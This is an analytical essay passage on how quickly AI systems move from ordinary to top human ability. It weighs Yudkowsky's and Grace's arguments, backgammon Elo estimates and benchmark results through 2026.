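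Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that one design may be hard to reach from another even if the two are similar. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may barely move, but repairing it might take only an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose first home-made car is equally slow still has nearly all of that design work to do. Similarly, less able people may have the full human design with some damage, for example from harmful mutations, while an AI that performs equally badly may lack that design altogether.

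This reply undermines Yudkowsky's inference but does not establish the opposite one. If mutation alone would produce a wide range of human ability, the width of that range is little evidence of how hard it is to build a better AI. AI Impacts agrees that human variation by itself supports almost no conclusion about the pace of AI. The argument for a slow crossing of that range therefore has to depend on the record of actual programs.

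### Attempts to reconcile the two views

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and then found Grace's data convincing too. In his post he tried several ways of fitting them together.

Alexander accepted that harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the differences should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. He then suggested that human brains may be badly suited to chess. A child who can use a powerful computer only to play *Minecraft* could build a calculator out of blocks in the game, but it would be extremely slow. Poor chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, and so play about as badly as anyone could. The range of human skill would then cover nearly the whole scale, and any program would need a long time to cross it. But he objected that driving uses abilities for which brains are well suited, and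 self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

Another possibility was that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average happens to fall within the human range. Alexander thought this was true but was surprised that it happened so often. "alexsloat" pointed out that the tasks being discussed are selected for being ones where programs and people are comparable, which would make the pattern much less surprising.

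Last, he suggested that the human range really is enormous. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is 275 to 500. Alexander thought the spread among the men was about equal to the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his own figures, the spread is 450 and the gap is 550 to 775, so the comparison somewhat favours his suggestion. He also had little confidence in brain volume as a measure of intelligence.

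Backgammon provides a rough test of whether the human range is narrow. An untrained network won about 1% of its games against Gammontool, and Tesauro estimated that a beginner would win about 40% and an expert about 75%. By the Elo formula, these win rates place the untrained network 798 points below Gammontool, the beginner 70 below and the expert 191 above. The beginner is therefore about 730 points above the untrained network but only about 260 below the expert.

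This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a narrow range of human skill with a wide range below it. The self-taught network crossed that lower range in a small fraction of its training, but it never reached expert level without hand-made features. The distance between two levels of play is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to get from one to the other.

Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) separates competence from the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, plays far better than an ordinary person largely because he has practised for hours a day since he was five. People's competence varies widely, but their rates of learning may be much more similar. Barnett notes that AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000, so it took 2,000 times as much practice.

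His distinction helps explain why both sides can cite the same games. AlphaZero went from random moves to well beyond any human within hours, but developing such methods, and computers fast enough to use them, had taken decades. Yudkowsky's rapid crossing describes a single training run fairly well, while Grace's slow one describes the history of a field. For general AI, the important question is how much of that history researchers must still work through after a system reaches ordinary human ability.

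### Recent benchmark results

General AI systems have recently passed human scores very quickly on some tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. Human test-takers averaged 60%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on evaluations meant to stay difficult for years.

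However, nine months is not the time taken to cross the human range in abstract reasoning, because a percentage score measures a system against the difficulty of one set of questions and does not place it on a scale from beginners to the best people. If researchers had tested chess programs only against one opponent rated 1500, a program rated 900 would have scored 3%, an average person rated 1570 would have scored 60%, and a program rated 1800 would have scored 85%. From then on the test would have been nearly useless, although the best people were still rated 1,000 points above the program.

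The short interval also depends on when measurement began. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, and its makers designed it to be hard for the models of the time, so its scores do not show earlier progress in reasoning. A chess record measured this way might have started in the 1980s.

But the speed is still remarkable. In the chess example, programs would have taken 18 years to gain 900 points at their average rate.

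In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to measure directly when AI overtakes people. Its researchers used a method that places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale, and treated groups of people as additional models. They included 30 of the 38 available benchmarks, mainly technical and scientific ones.

| Human group | Score on the common scale | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
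| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Models went from average to expert in about two and a half years. The gap between expert and top performer is the same size, 1.99 on this scale, and is forecast to take about as long to close. Going from average to top performer would then take about five years, compared with the 16 years backgammon programs took to go from intermediate level to parity.

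The human scores are the weakest part of this estimate. Most groups have only two to four data points, and the top level has two, from a leading player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the researchers included every benchmark, average people scored higher than experts, because researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions that are easy for humans and hard for AI. A single scale cannot rank all the human groups and AI models, because different questions are difficult for each.

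The group later replaced the single scale with four separate skills. By the end of August 2026, it rated the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge, but only at about the level of a skilled generalist in carrying out long tasks. In abstract reasoning, the models had probably passed average people but were still behind experts, and the group forecast that models would pass the top performers by mid-2028. The estimates were unstable, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently on some skills.

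Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that models passed expert scores between 2023 and 2026 in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and some forms of diagnosis, but that people kept a decisive advantage in reliability over long tasks, in genuinely new problems and in learning from few examples. This resembles Alexander's suggestion that a program can be far above people in some abilities and far below them in others.

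These results weaken the case for expecting general AI to take decades to go from ordinary to outstanding ability, since the interval has been a few years on many well-defined tests. They also count against the most extreme version of the opposing view, which Alexander illustrated with an AI that reaches ordinary ability one day and Einstein's the next.

Paid work is harder to judge than tests. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) reported in April that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Researchers disagree about how such failures will end. The evaluation group METR has found evidence of rapid surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech says its own research overturns that view.
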